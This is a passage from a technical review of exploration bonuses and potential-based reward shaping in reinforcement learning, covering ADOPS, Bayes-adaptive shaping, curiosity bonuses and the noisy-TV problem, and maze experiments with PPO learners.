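Fully cancelling the bonus removes more of it than is needed to preserve the best policy. The total bonus can differ between actions as long as the best actions remain best. Forbes and colleagues built their 2025 method, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), on this weaker requirement.

The method needs separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Write V_E and Q_E for the task values and V_I for the value of future bonuses. For an action that earns the bonus F and leads to s', define

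gap = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s')).

The first bracket is the combined value of the state, and the second is the combined value of taking this action there. ADOPS adds a correction to the bonus:

- if the action is worse than the policy on the task (Q_E < V_E), the correction is min(0, gap − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number;
- if it is at least as good (Q_E ≥ V_E), the correction is max(0, gap).

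The bonus for a bad action falls just enough to make that action slightly worse overall, and the bonus for a good action rises just enough to keep that action from looking worse. If the bonus already leaves the actions in the right order, it is unchanged.

With the one-sided bonus of 1 for each move from A to B and a goal worth 4, finishing from B is worth 4. Going back for one lap and then finishing is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 on the task and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in bonuses, or 4.14 in total. Finishing immediately is therefore worth 0.14 less, so ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.14 from the learner's reward for going back. The move from A to B keeps its full bonus because the learner has no alternative to it. PBIM would have taken back the bonus even from a learner that went straight to the goal.

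This calculation used the optimal values. The practical version uses values for the learner's current policy, estimated by models trained alongside that policy. It doesn't require episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions. Instead, the proof assumes that the learner settles only on *stable* policies. A policy is unstable if one action in one state can be changed so that the new action is at least as good as the old one under the old policy's values, and strictly better under the new policy's values.

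Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent learner would discover such a small improvement. But the learner shuttling beside the locked door in the earlier corridor is one action away from a far better policy and may never try that action. The argument assumes that this failure doesn't happen, and the correction does little to prevent it. Until the learner earns some task reward, its estimates of V_E and Q_E may all be zero, so every action counts as "at least as good" and ADOPS never reduces a bonus.

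Value estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also propose ADOPES, a variant that multiplies the correction by a weight rising from 0 to 1. This is almost the reverse of PIES, because the learner keeps its bonuses while the correction grows stronger.

ADOPS can preserve the best policies with terms that are not potential-based. Forbes and colleagues prove that such terms exist by using a bonus equal to the task reward, F = R. Adding it doubles every return, so the order of all policies stays the same. But the bonus's total depends on the learner's actions, so no schedule for subtracting earlier bonuses can produce it.

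This doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, which concerns terms that must be safe in every environment. Harutyunyan and colleagues note in a footnote that the potential-based form is necessary "given no knowledge of the MDP dynamics", where the dynamics are how actions change the state. ADOPS gets this knowledge from its value estimates and fits its corrections to one environment.

Numbers fitted to one environment are not safe in others. If the goal's reward drops from 4 to 1 and the designer keeps the old penalty of 0.14 for going back, a lap followed by finishing is worth −0.14 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.57, more than the 1 for finishing at once. ADOPS would raise the penalty to just over 0.71. It finds a safe term for each environment, and it can be no more reliable than the estimates it uses.

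### Treating the learner's history as part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues take a different approach to the count that was missing from cell B, adding the learner's entire history to the state. Each state is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the physical situation and h is the record of all states, actions and task rewards so far. A count or prediction-error bonus becomes an ordinary function of the state again, because anyone with the full record could recalculate it.

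This is a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process. The learner has a probability for each environment it might be in, and it updates these probabilities as it gathers experience. A policy that chooses actions based on ⟨s, h⟩ is a learning algorithm, because it specifies how to act after any possible experience. The best policy earns the highest expected return while it learns, averaged over the possible environments.

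Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar on a weed that gives 21 points for every step the caterpillar spends eating. A nearby bush has a 10 percent chance of giving 150 points per step and otherwise gives nothing. The caterpillar loses 5 points each time it moves between the plants, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Staying on the weed is worth 21/0.05 = 420, while trying the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600.

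Many standard algorithms act as if they will never learn anything more. Such a learner compares staying on the weed, worth 420, with moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens, worth 280. It therefore stays on the weed and never learns about the bush. An exploration bonus can make up for the value of learning, which this comparison omits.

To describe what a bonus should reward, Lidayan and colleagues split the optimal value of ⟨s, h⟩ into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the physical state would be worth with the learner's initial beliefs, V*(⟨s, h₀⟩). The *value of information* is what the experience adds:

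V*(⟨s, h⟩) − V*(⟨s, h₀⟩).

Being on the bush while knowing nothing about it is worth 637, the value of opportunity there. If the caterpillar finds food, its prospects rise to 3,000, so the value of information is 2,363. If it finds none, they fall to 394, and the value of information is −243. Bad news can count as a loss under this definition, even though it stops the caterpillar from wasting more time. Averaged over both outcomes, the information is worth about 18 points.

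A bonus for getting nearer to a goal is a proxy for the value of opportunity. Count, entropy and prediction-error bonuses are proxies for the value of information, and they mislead the learner when they differ from it. In the noisy-TV problem, the prediction error stays high, but the value of information is zero because nothing on the screen helps the learner get more reward. A count bonus would fade if the television repeated a few images, but not if it kept showing new ones.

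The enlarged state also allows a new version of the shaping theorem. Give every history a potential, and pay

F(hₜ) = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁).

Lidayan and colleagues proved that this form is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best learning algorithm under the combined reward is also best under the task reward. It is sufficient because the sum of the bonuses telescopes to the potential of the initial history, which no action can change. To prove necessity, they take a bonus that differs from the required form by Δ and construct an environment with two possible first actions. One action earns Δ/2 more task reward, but adding the bonus makes the other action better.

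The theorem applies directly to *meta-learning*, in which an outer program trains a learning algorithm over many tasks. The outer program receives the bonuses, while the inner learner sees histories that contain only task rewards. In this setting, the designer can use almost any measure of useful experience as the potential, including one that rises and falls.

The guarantee weakens when the algorithm maximises the combined reward over only the next k steps. It can then lose up to 2γᵏ(Φmax + Rmax × γ/(1 − γ)) in task return, where Φmax and Rmax are the largest magnitudes of the potential and the task reward. With γ = 0.99, Φmax = 10 and Rmax = 1, this bound is about 80 for k = 100 and 1.4 for k = 500.

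### Potentials that only rise

Most designers train a single policy for a single task and care more about the final policy than about the returns during training. For them, the potential left over at the end of an episode matters again. In an episode of N steps that starts at training step t, this leftover term is γᴺΦ(hₜ₊N), which depends on what the policy has led the learner to experience by then.

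Lidayan and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 deals with this term by requiring a potential that never decreases and has an upper bound. Such a potential eventually levels off, so for any ε > 0 there is a point in training after which it rises by less than ε in total. From then on, the bonus can offset less than ε of lost task return, so a policy that is optimal under the combined reward has a task return within ε of the optimum.

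For a machine with 100 levers, the number of different levers tried so far is a suitable potential. It cannot exceed 100, and once it reaches 100, the bonus is the same whichever lever the learner pulls. If the supply of new levers were unlimited, the potential would have no upper limit and the proof would fail.

The theorem doesn't establish when the potential levels off, and before then the bonus can still distort the choice of policy. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the best policy under the combined reward, since the potential levels off even if the learner has just stopped exploring.

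The proof also requires episodes of equal length. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 100, the final term is about 60 if the episode lasts 50 steps and 13 if it lasts 200, so the bonus favours short episodes even when the learner has nothing left to discover. When an episode ends early, Lidayan and colleagues correct for this by adding all the shaping rewards the learner would have received if its history had stayed unchanged until the usual final step.

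Raw prediction error fails the condition because it can decrease as well as increase. If the designer uses the latest error as the potential, the potential rises when the learner faces the noisy television and falls when the learner looks away. A policy can therefore gain an advantage at the end of every episode by finishing in front of the television. An entropy bonus has the same flaw. A policy's entropy falls when the learner settles on the best action and rises again when the learner returns to random choices, so the incentive to act randomly never runs out.

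Lidayan and colleagues split curiosity into two parts to keep it within the theorem. The first uses ordinary potential-based shaping to reward unfamiliar states, based on the error of a prediction model that doesn't change during an episode. The second uses a potential based on the learner's history, which tracks the best accuracy so far of a model that predicts the effects of actions, tested on a fixed set of examples. Watching the television can't keep raising this accuracy, because its random images remain unpredictable.

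The division requires the designer to choose the test examples and replace them occasionally so that there is something left to learn. Each replacement restarts the second potential. The examples then have to stay fixed for enough episodes for that potential to level off, because the guarantee doesn't take effect until it does.

### Whether a bonus should survive the end of an episode

PBIM cancels all bonuses at the end of an episode. Lidayan and colleagues call this inappropriate for bonuses that measure information, because what the learner has observed keeps some of its value after the episode ends. A robot that returns to its starting position loses its progress through the maze, but it can still use what it learned about the walls.

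They do use Grześ's zero final potential in their meta-learning experiment, where each inner learner has only ten pulls on a pair of slot-machine arms. What it has learned is useless after the tenth pull, so a final potential of zero is accurate. For ordinary training, they carry the history's potential over to the next episode.

Forbes and colleagues did not address the objection in their 2025 paper. The objection doesn't affect the PBIM proof, which guarantees the same best policies in every episode, even before a potential levels off. The two methods differ in how much the learner gains from a discovery. If exploring raises the carried-over potential by 10 in a 200-step episode with γ = 0.99, the learner keeps about 1.3 points at the end under the other method. Under PBIM it keeps none, so an episode spent exploring is worth exactly its task return.

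If the combined reward ranks policies for an episode exactly as the task reward does, it can't also favour a policy that earns less in that episode but gathers information for later ones. Lidayan and colleagues keep the incentive to gather information by accepting some distortion of the ranking early in training. PBIM avoids this distortion but loses the incentive.

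## Experiments with curiosity and novelty bonuses

Most of the well-known curiosity experiments used none of the conversions or corrections just described. The researchers either added a weighted bonus to the task reward or trained the learner on the bonus alone. These experiments therefore show how an uncorrected bonus affects a learner.

### How a program computes the bonus

Count-based bonuses usually shrink as 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. With 1/√n, the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth.

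Pseudo-counts replace the table of visits when the learner sees images, which rarely repeat exactly. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), a model assigns each image a probability based on the images so far, and the program checks how much that probability rises when the image appears once more. If it rises from 3/10 to 4/11, the pseudo-count is 3, because the frequency of an image that had appeared 3 times in 10 would rise by the same amount. In tests on five Atari games where random exploration does badly, a bonus based on pseudo-counts brought quick progress in several, especially Venture and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must find keys, open doors and avoid traps in a maze of rooms, and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

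The simplest prediction-error bonus comes from a model that predicts the next image pixel by pixel. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of a learner looking at leaves in a breeze. The model can never predict where each leaf will be, so the bonus stays high even though the leaves don't matter. They wanted the model to predict only things that the learner controls or that can affect it. Their method has four parts:

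1. An encoder turns each image s into a list of numbers φ(s), called its features.
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action came between them. The program trains the encoder and the inverse model together on this guess, so the features mostly keep what helps to identify the action.
3. A forward model receives φ(sₜ) and the action, and predicts the next features, φ(sₜ₊₁).
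4. The bonus is (η/2)‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², where φ̂ is the forward model's prediction and η is a scale factor.

Pathak and colleagues tested these *inverse-dynamics features* in nine rooms built with the 3D game Doom, where the only reward was 1 point for finding a vest. A learner that started 270 steps from the vest always found it with a bonus and never without one. From 350 steps away, the learner with inverse-dynamics features found the vest in two of three runs, while one with a bonus based on predicting pixels never did. When they replaced 40 percent of the image with white noise, the learner with inverse-dynamics features still always found the vest from 270 steps away, but the one that predicted pixels did much worse than before.

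Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the prediction of the next image. Their program uses a target network, a neural network with fixed random weights, to turn each image x into a list of numbers f(x) that have no particular meaning. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the images the learner has seen. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is low for familiar images and high for new ones.

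Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. Random network distillation removes the second, because the target network always gives the same output for the same image. It also removes the third if the predictor can match the target network exactly.

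*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) counts it as a drawback that this bonus disappears as the predictor adapts. For the task reward, that is an advantage, because the bonus fades without a schedule. But Burda and colleagues also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns vary, to keep its scale consistent. With this scaling, a designer can't tell from the chosen weight alone how strongly the bonus will compete with the task late in training.

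### What a noisy television is worth

Suppose a television shows one of ten equally likely images at each step, and each image is represented as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in that image's position and 0 everywhere else. The best prediction is 0.1 in every position. Whichever image appears, the squared error is then 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, and further training can't reduce it.

With γ = 0.99, watching the television forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90 times the weight w on the bonus. If a goal 50 steps away is worth 1 point and ends the episode, and everything else is so familiar that its bonus has faded, walking to the goal is worth 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605. Watching is therefore better whenever w is above 0.605/90, or about 0.0067. If the episode has no time limit, the best plan is either to leave at once or never to leave, because watching for a while and then leaving is worth something in between.

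A time limit creates a third possibility. If episodes stop after 200 steps and w is between 0.0067 and about 0.017, the best plan is to watch for 150 steps and then reach the goal just in time. The learner reaches the goal in every episode, so its success rate would show nothing wrong.

A weight below 0.0067 makes walking to the goal the optimal policy again. But as with the locked door in the corridor, this doesn't help a learner that has never reached the goal. A smaller weight shrinks all its bonuses by the same factor, so the television still gives a larger bonus than a familiar corridor.

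Random network distillation behaves like a count bonus here. With only ten images, the bonus fades because the predictor can learn the target's output for all of them, but static that never repeats would keep the bonus high.

### Televisions in mazes and games

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built the thought experiment in a simulated 3D maze with nine rooms. The learner started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Its only task reward was 1 point for reaching the goal. It never reached the goal without a bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time when given a prediction-error bonus.

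They then added a television to the maze and an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tested two versions of the bonus, one with inverse-dynamics features and one with features from a fixed random network. With the television present, agents trained on either version learned far more slowly, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

Inverse-dynamics features had worked despite white noise in the Doom rooms, but the learner's actions didn't cause that noise. In the maze, a new picture on the screen is good evidence that the learner has just pressed the button. The inverse model can use the picture to identify the action, so training does not push the features to exclude the screen.

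Burda and colleagues built the artificial maze because they had not noticed the problem in their experiments with games. It did appear in games in their work on random network distillation, where they used "sticky actions", a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the learner's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, a learner with a forward-prediction bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across, and the two rooms look quite different, so the doorway was unpredictable in the same way as the television.

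This learner scored 400 points on average. A learner without any bonus scored 2,497, and one with random network distillation scored 8,152, against a human average of 4,753. The forward-prediction bonus also lowered the score in Private Eye, where the learner behaved similarly, from 105 without a bonus to 33.

Bank Heist contains a trap of this kind even without sticky actions. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite on the police. Banks reappear in random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found that a learner trained only on a bonus with inverse-dynamics features kept driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the new banks or the explosions. New banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, which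 raised the score even as the learner covered less and less of the maze.

### Rewarding only what the learner can still learn

The oldest remedy is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 1991, the same year as his original prediction-error bonus. Watching the television would earn no reward, because the prediction error is 0.9 both before and after training. However, the program has to calculate how much each new experience improved the model, and Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do this. Burda and colleagues also considered such methods too computationally demanding to scale up, so they looked for a prediction problem without randomness.

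Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead estimate the randomness and subtract it. Their model predicts the next image and the variance of each part of the image around that prediction. This variance is called *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce. In training, a high predicted variance reduces the penalty for a large error but adds a penalty of its own, so the model does best when its predicted variance matches its actual errors. The bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance times a weight η, averaged over the image.

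For the television, each of the ten numbers is 1 with probability 0.1, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The total variance is 0.9, which exactly cancels the error if η = 1. In Mario and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used η = 2. With accurate variance estimates, this makes the bonus for the television negative, so the learner avoids the television instead of ignoring it. It would also avoid random events that were worth investigating.

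Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested their method with noise that the learner could trigger. In grid worlds of four and six rooms, an action that did nothing else replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. A learner given an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer states than it did without the noise, while their own learner was almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders, the extra action replaced the game image with random photographs. This trapped learners that used inverse-dynamics features or random network distillation. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that random network distillation remains vulnerable whenever the trap contains many new images. Without the photographs, those two bonuses did better than theirs, which worked directly on pixels.

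They also acknowledge that the subtraction is not guaranteed to be accurate. Variance estimates are least reliable for unfamiliar images, which are the ones an exploring learner is supposed to find.

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, avoid estimating the variance by measuring how well a model can reconstruct an outcome, given the information that was impossible to predict. They compare the problem to betting on a hidden die roll. Nobody can predict the result, but someone who knows the rules can explain it completely after seeing the roll.

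One network takes the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a code z for the unpredictable part of the outcome. A second network takes the state, the action and z, and reconstructs the outcome. The bonus is the reconstruction error plus a term that measures how much z depends on the state and the action. Without that second term, z could copy the whole outcome, and the error would vanish everywhere, including in new rooms. For the television, z records which of the ten images appeared. The choice of image doesn't depend on anything the learner did, and recording it makes the reconstruction exact, so the bonus goes to zero.

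Jarrett and colleagues tested the hindsight method in a small maze with four obstacles and a marker behind each. They compared it with random network distillation and with BYOL-Explore, the strong prediction-error method on which it builds. Without noise, all three methods reached every marker. When the obstacles moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the first two markers, while the other two methods still reached all four. When a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of all frames, both BYOL-Explore and random network distillation did worse. In the hardest setting, this layer appeared whenever the learner chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore then repeatedly chose to do nothing, random network distillation did much worse, and the hindsight method did as well as it had without noise.

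In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no game reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight method found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well, so the hindsight method's protection seems to do little harm when it isn't needed. These results come from three runs per setting. Jarrett and colleagues also tested ten hard Atari games, but with only one run each.

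They count Bank Heist as a success too, because the hindsight method scored far higher than BYOL-Explore. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, whose trapped learner scored high while their better explorer scored low. The bonuses and training methods differed, so both results may be right, but a learner's score in this game evidently doesn't show whether it has escaped the trap.

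Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress and found a cheaper way to measure it. Instead of keeping the old prediction model for comparison, they train a second model to estimate the errors that the old one made. The bonus is

(expected log error before the last update) − (log error now).

For the television, the two terms are equal and the bonus is zero. If training halves an error, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69, whether the error falls from 0.9 to 0.45 or from 0.002 to 0.001. Small refinements to an already accurate prediction can therefore receive as large a bonus as a real discovery. Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is zero when the model has learned nothing, assuming that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent from step to step.

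The first experiment compared the methods on pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to the same 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The new method's bonus faded for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The variance method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 and favoured one kind over the other until then. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, the new method visited the most places when one wall showed random pixels or when standing idle brought up random photographs. Without noise, a method based on the distance between states visited slightly more.

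MountainCar, a driving task, gives the clearest comparison of noisy and noise-free conditions. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each learner reached. The noisy version added a control that froze the true state and returned random observations.

| Bonus | Cells reached without noise (%) | Cells reached with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
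| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning progress lost the least performance to noise, but four other methods beat it when there was no noise, including two that the table leaves out. A designer who knows that a task contains little randomness may therefore do better with a bonus that is less robust to noise. In the noisy version, the lead of learning progress over disagreement among models is smaller than the variation between its own five runs. Hou and colleagues did not test the hindsight method, so their comparison doesn't establish whether it is better than learning progress.

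Every bonus in these studies copes with some kinds of noise better than others:

| Bonus | Noise it withstood | Noise that trapped it or slowed it down |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of pixels | None of the kinds tested | White noise in part of the image; noise that an action switches on |
| Inverse-dynamics features | White noise that no action causes | A television with a channel button; photographs that an action brings up |
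| Random network distillation | Sticky actions; obstacles that move at random | Random pixels over the whole image; photographs that an action brings up |
| Error minus predicted variance | Switched-on noise in grid worlds, Mario and Space Invaders | Random observations in MountainCar |
| Hindsight | Random obstacles, random pixels, switched-on noise, sticky actions | Random pixels over the whole image, but only briefly |
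| Learning progress | A noisy wall; photographs that an action brings up | Random observations in MountainCar, but only slightly |

The last two rows look best partly because each method's designers chose the tests, most of which use obvious noise, such as static or unrelated photographs. A harder test would include something the learner could keep learning about for a very long time without any benefit to the task, such as an endless supply of crossword puzzles. A bonus for learning progress would reward each improvement, as intended, and the learner would still never reach the goal. In Lidayan and colleagues' terms, the remedies separate what can be learned from what cannot, but the value of information also depends on whether it leads to more task reward.

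### When nothing in the environment is random

Many experiments suggest that curiosity works well in games. Burda and colleagues trained learners in 54 environments on prediction error alone, without access to the score. With inverse-dynamics features, the learner scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Each missing brick makes the pattern less familiar, so the learner collected points as a side effect of looking for surprises. It also avoided losing its last life, because that brought back the complete wall, which it had seen many times.

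Burda and colleagues suspect that this reflects how people design games. Designers hold players' interest by showing them new things as they progress, which makes novelty a good proxy for progress. But in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious learner did worse than random play. Real tasks aren't designed to line up novelty with success, so results from games probably overstate how well such bonuses work elsewhere.

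Even among games, the bonuses help less widely than their success in Montezuma's Revenge suggests. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compares several bonuses using the same learning algorithm and amount of training. In five of six games known to be hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner occasionally takes a random action. In easier Atari games, they typically reduced the score. The methods had often been developed on Montezuma's Revenge, and success there did not predict success in the other hard games.

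The results for random network distillation are somewhat better but follow a similar pattern. Burda and colleagues trained on nearly 2 billion frames per experiment and found large gains over no bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. In Gravitar and Solaris the bonus made little difference, and in Pitfall! no learner found any positive reward. A bonus can do harm in easier games even without a noisy television, because a learner that already gets frequent points doesn't need help finding them, and seeking novelty takes time away from scoring.

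Burda and colleagues also noticed a behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge that they call "dancing with skulls". Once the learner had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and tentatively suggest that these dangerous states are harder to reach than safe ones and therefore rarer in the learner's past experience, so the predictor still makes errors on them.

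The dancing may have been partly due to a design choice by Burda and colleagues, who let returns from the bonus continue after the player died because this led learners to explore more rooms. Suppose a learner expects future bonuses worth 10 points and considers a jump with a 10 percent risk of death. If death ended the bonuses, that risk would reduce the expected total by 1 point. If the bonuses continue in the next game, the learner loses only the time spent replaying familiar rooms, which earn little bonus. Returns from the game score did stop at death, but by the time the dancing began, the learner had little future score to lose.

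The dancing did no obvious damage, since it came after the learner had collected what it could. Burda and colleagues observed it while watching the learner play, and didn't measure how often it happened or whether it lost the learner points. For a robot, though, a bonus for rarely visited states would also reward visiting states that are rare because they are dangerous, unless the task reward included a large enough penalty for damage.

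The first level of the same game has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate reward for opening others. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for that loss, so the learner rarely stumbled on the solution. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

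A bonus can also come from a language model's judgement of what is interesting or promising. *Motif* (2023) describes such a bonus for the dungeon game NetHack. The reward comes from a language model's preferences, so it reflects human ideas of good play and works more like an estimate of how promising a situation is than a measure of surprise. A learner trained on this bonus alone played in a recognisably human way. It concentrated on survival, killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer.

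In one task, finding the game's Oracle, the learner's behaviour no longer matched human intuition when it received both the bonus and the game's own reward. *Motif* calls this "misalignment by composition". Testing added terms separately can miss this problem, because two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour may not do so when combined.

Suppose, for example, that a learner can choose among three behaviours. The first earns 10 points of task reward and no bonus, the second earns no task reward and a bonus of 10, and the third earns 6 of each. A learner trained on either reward alone never settles on the third. If the two rewards are added with equal weights, the third behaviour earns 12 and the others 10, so the third becomes the best. Lowering the weight on the bonus below 2/3 makes the first behaviour best again, but a designer who had only tested the two rewards separately would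 have had no reason to lower it.

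## Experiments with shaping terms and converted bonuses

Most of the curiosity bonuses in these experiments could change the best policy, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the reward and how much from the learner. A correctly applied potential-based term does not change the best policy, so if training still goes wrong with one, the cause must be the learning process.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, studied this with 160 training runs in two small mazes. They fixed the conditions, measurements and statistical tests of each experiment before running it. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common method that trains a policy alongside a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each situation. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, PPO makes that action slightly more likely. Errors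 in the critic's estimates on later steps also affect this update, but with these settings their weight falls by about 6 percent per step, to roughly a third after 17 steps. Shaping rewards cancel over a whole episode, which here could last 324 steps, so they can be far from cancelling over the shorter stretch that most affects each update.

The critic also determines whether shaping has any effect. If it subtracted Φ(s) from its estimate for every state, the surprises would be the same as without shaping, and the term would have no effect. Shaping therefore works only until the critic has learned the potential. In these mazes the critic could never learn it fully, because the program calculated the potential from the whole map, while the learner had no memory and saw only the nearest 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells.

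### Three effects on individual steps

Each maze was a 9 by 9 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. A line of wall or lava with a single opening lay between them, in a new place each time. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward, and reaching the goal earned close to 1 point if the learner was quick. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start, so it was −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One version measured distance in a straight line and the other along the shortest walkable path.

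Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into two parts:

F = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s').

The bracket rewards progress, and the rest is called the *per-step term*. With γ = 0.99 and negative potentials, this term gives a small bonus for every step, even for turning on the spot or bumping into a wall, and the bonus is largest far from the goal. A learner that stays at its starting distance for 324 steps collects 3.24 points from it, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 0.1. With discounting, the whole shaping reward is worth 0.96 for staying at the starting distance and 1 for reaching the goal, so staying away no longer has an advantage. But a learner that judges by short stretches of experience may not discover this.

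The second effect comes from the rule that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Lava ends the episode, so stepping into it raises the potential from a negative number to zero and earns a bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus is about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Walking on to the goal would earn the same 0.5 over several steps, plus the task reward, so stepping into lava is never the best choice. But early in training, the learner has rarely or never received the task reward, while stepping into lava gives the bonus immediately.

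The third effect concerns the one-sided bonus, max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)), which Khabibullaev and Dandekar included as a control, using straight-line distance. A round trip between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, because the learner has to turn round at each end, and repeating it forever earns a bonus of up to 2 points. The bonus is largest next to the goal, where entering the goal earns only about 1.1 points, so the best policy is never to enter it.

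### What happened in the mazes

The table gives the results for the lava maze, with ten runs in each row. Average success is the success rate over all of training, so it depends on both how quickly and how well the agent learns. The last column covers the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

| View | Added term | Average success (%) | Final success (%) | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava (%) |
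|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | None | 56 | 76 | 1 | 22.5 |
| 7 × 7 | Straight-line potential | 45 | 61 | 3 | 53.3 |
| 7 × 7 | Shortest-path potential | 84 | 93 | 0 | 28.9 |
| 7 × 7 | One-sided bonus | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7.7 |
| 5 × 5 | None | 44 | 71 | 2 | 18.7 |
| 5 × 5 | Straight-line potential | 45 | 71 | 1 | 58.2 |
| 5 × 5 | Shortest-path potential | 79 | 89 | 0 | 43.0 |

The shortest-path potential helped, though the evidence for its advantage over no shaping is borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the term had no effect) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that unaided learners seldom died after about the first 100,000 steps. They failed by running out of time, usually without having crossed the lava, because they couldn't find the opening. The shortest path leads through that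 opening, whereas a straight line mostly leads into the lava.

The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to average success but more than doubled early deaths. The same guarantee holds for both potentials, so a designer can't use it to choose between them. Lowering the potential further in cells beside the lava didn't help either. The opening is in the line of lava, so the only safe route passes through cells with the lowered potential. Lowering it also raises the bonus for stepping from those cells into the lava, because the lava's potential must still be zero.

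The learner with the one-sided bonus failed to learn the task in all 20 runs, ten in the lava maze and ten in the wall maze. It looped in nearly every test episode. It also died less often than any other learner in the early lava episodes, which a designer who monitored only deaths would take as a good sign.

In the wall maze, the learner with the larger view already averaged 89 percent success without shaping, which left little room for improvement. With the smaller view, shaping seems to have hurt performance. The straight-line potential lowered average success from 94 to 82 percent (p = 0.002). With the shortest-path potential, the learner did well in seven of the ten runs but never learned in the other three, circling until time ran out. The average fell to 65 percent, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

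The per-step term was a plausible explanation for those three runs because, without discounting, an episode that ran out of time collected between 2.51 and 2.77 points, while one that reached the goal collected about 2.1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the goal, which turns the per-step term from a bonus into a small cost. Two of ten new runs still never learned, so the cause remains open. They suggest that a critic with such a narrow view may be unable to learn the shaped values, or that reward scaling may be responsible.

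The experiment used only small mazes, one learning method and one set of training settings. Part of the benefit of the shortest-path potential may also come from information about the map, which the learner couldn't see but which was contained in the rewards. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that information from the effect of shaping.

### Shifts, time limits and stored experience

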